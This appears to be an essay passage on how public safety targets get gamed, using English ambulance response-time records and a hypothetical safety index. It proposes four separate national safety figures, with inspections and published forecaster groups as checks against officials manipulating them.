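In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that at some services, the recorded times clustered just below eight minutes, with very few just above. Some services had altered their records. Even a service that kept accurate records had a reason to neglect patients it couldn't reach in time, since arriving after nine minutes missed the target just as arriving after 30 did.

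Using an index as a target can also misdirect spending. Suppose the government of country A promises to raise its total score, which gives equal weight to everyday safety and catastrophe readiness. A point of everyday safety costs $10 million and a point of readiness costs $20 million. The government will spend everything on everyday safety, even if a point of readiness would save five times as many lives. To correct this by changing the weights, the publisher would need to know what each point costs and how many lives it saves. A government that knew this could use the information directly and wouldn't need the index.

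A short set of separate figures makes this kind of neglect easier to see. One possible set is:

| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
| Years of life lost per person to accidents, violence and infection | Death records |
| The same figure for the worst-off tenth of districts | Death records by district |
| Yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1 per cent of the population | Several independent groups of forecasters, with the range of their answers |
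| Share of important protections that work when inspectors test them | Surprise inspections |

The first two figures show how much ordinary harm there is and whether some places have much more of it. The third covers disasters that the records miss, and the fourth can reveal that an alarm has failed before anybody needs it. The set leaves out injuries and fear, which a country could add if it accepts a longer list. If all four figures improve, the country has become safer in every respect they cover, however a reader weights them. If only some improve, the office should report that and leave the total blank.

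Officials could still manipulate these figures by testing only alarms they know work or by hiring optimistic forecasters. An independent inspector who picks the alarms at random would prevent the first. The second is harder to prevent, because years may pass before anyone can tell an optimistic forecaster from an accurate one. The office should therefore publish each group's forecasts separately and keep the same groups from year to year. Readers will then be able to see when the average has fallen only because a pessimistic group left, not because the country became safer.
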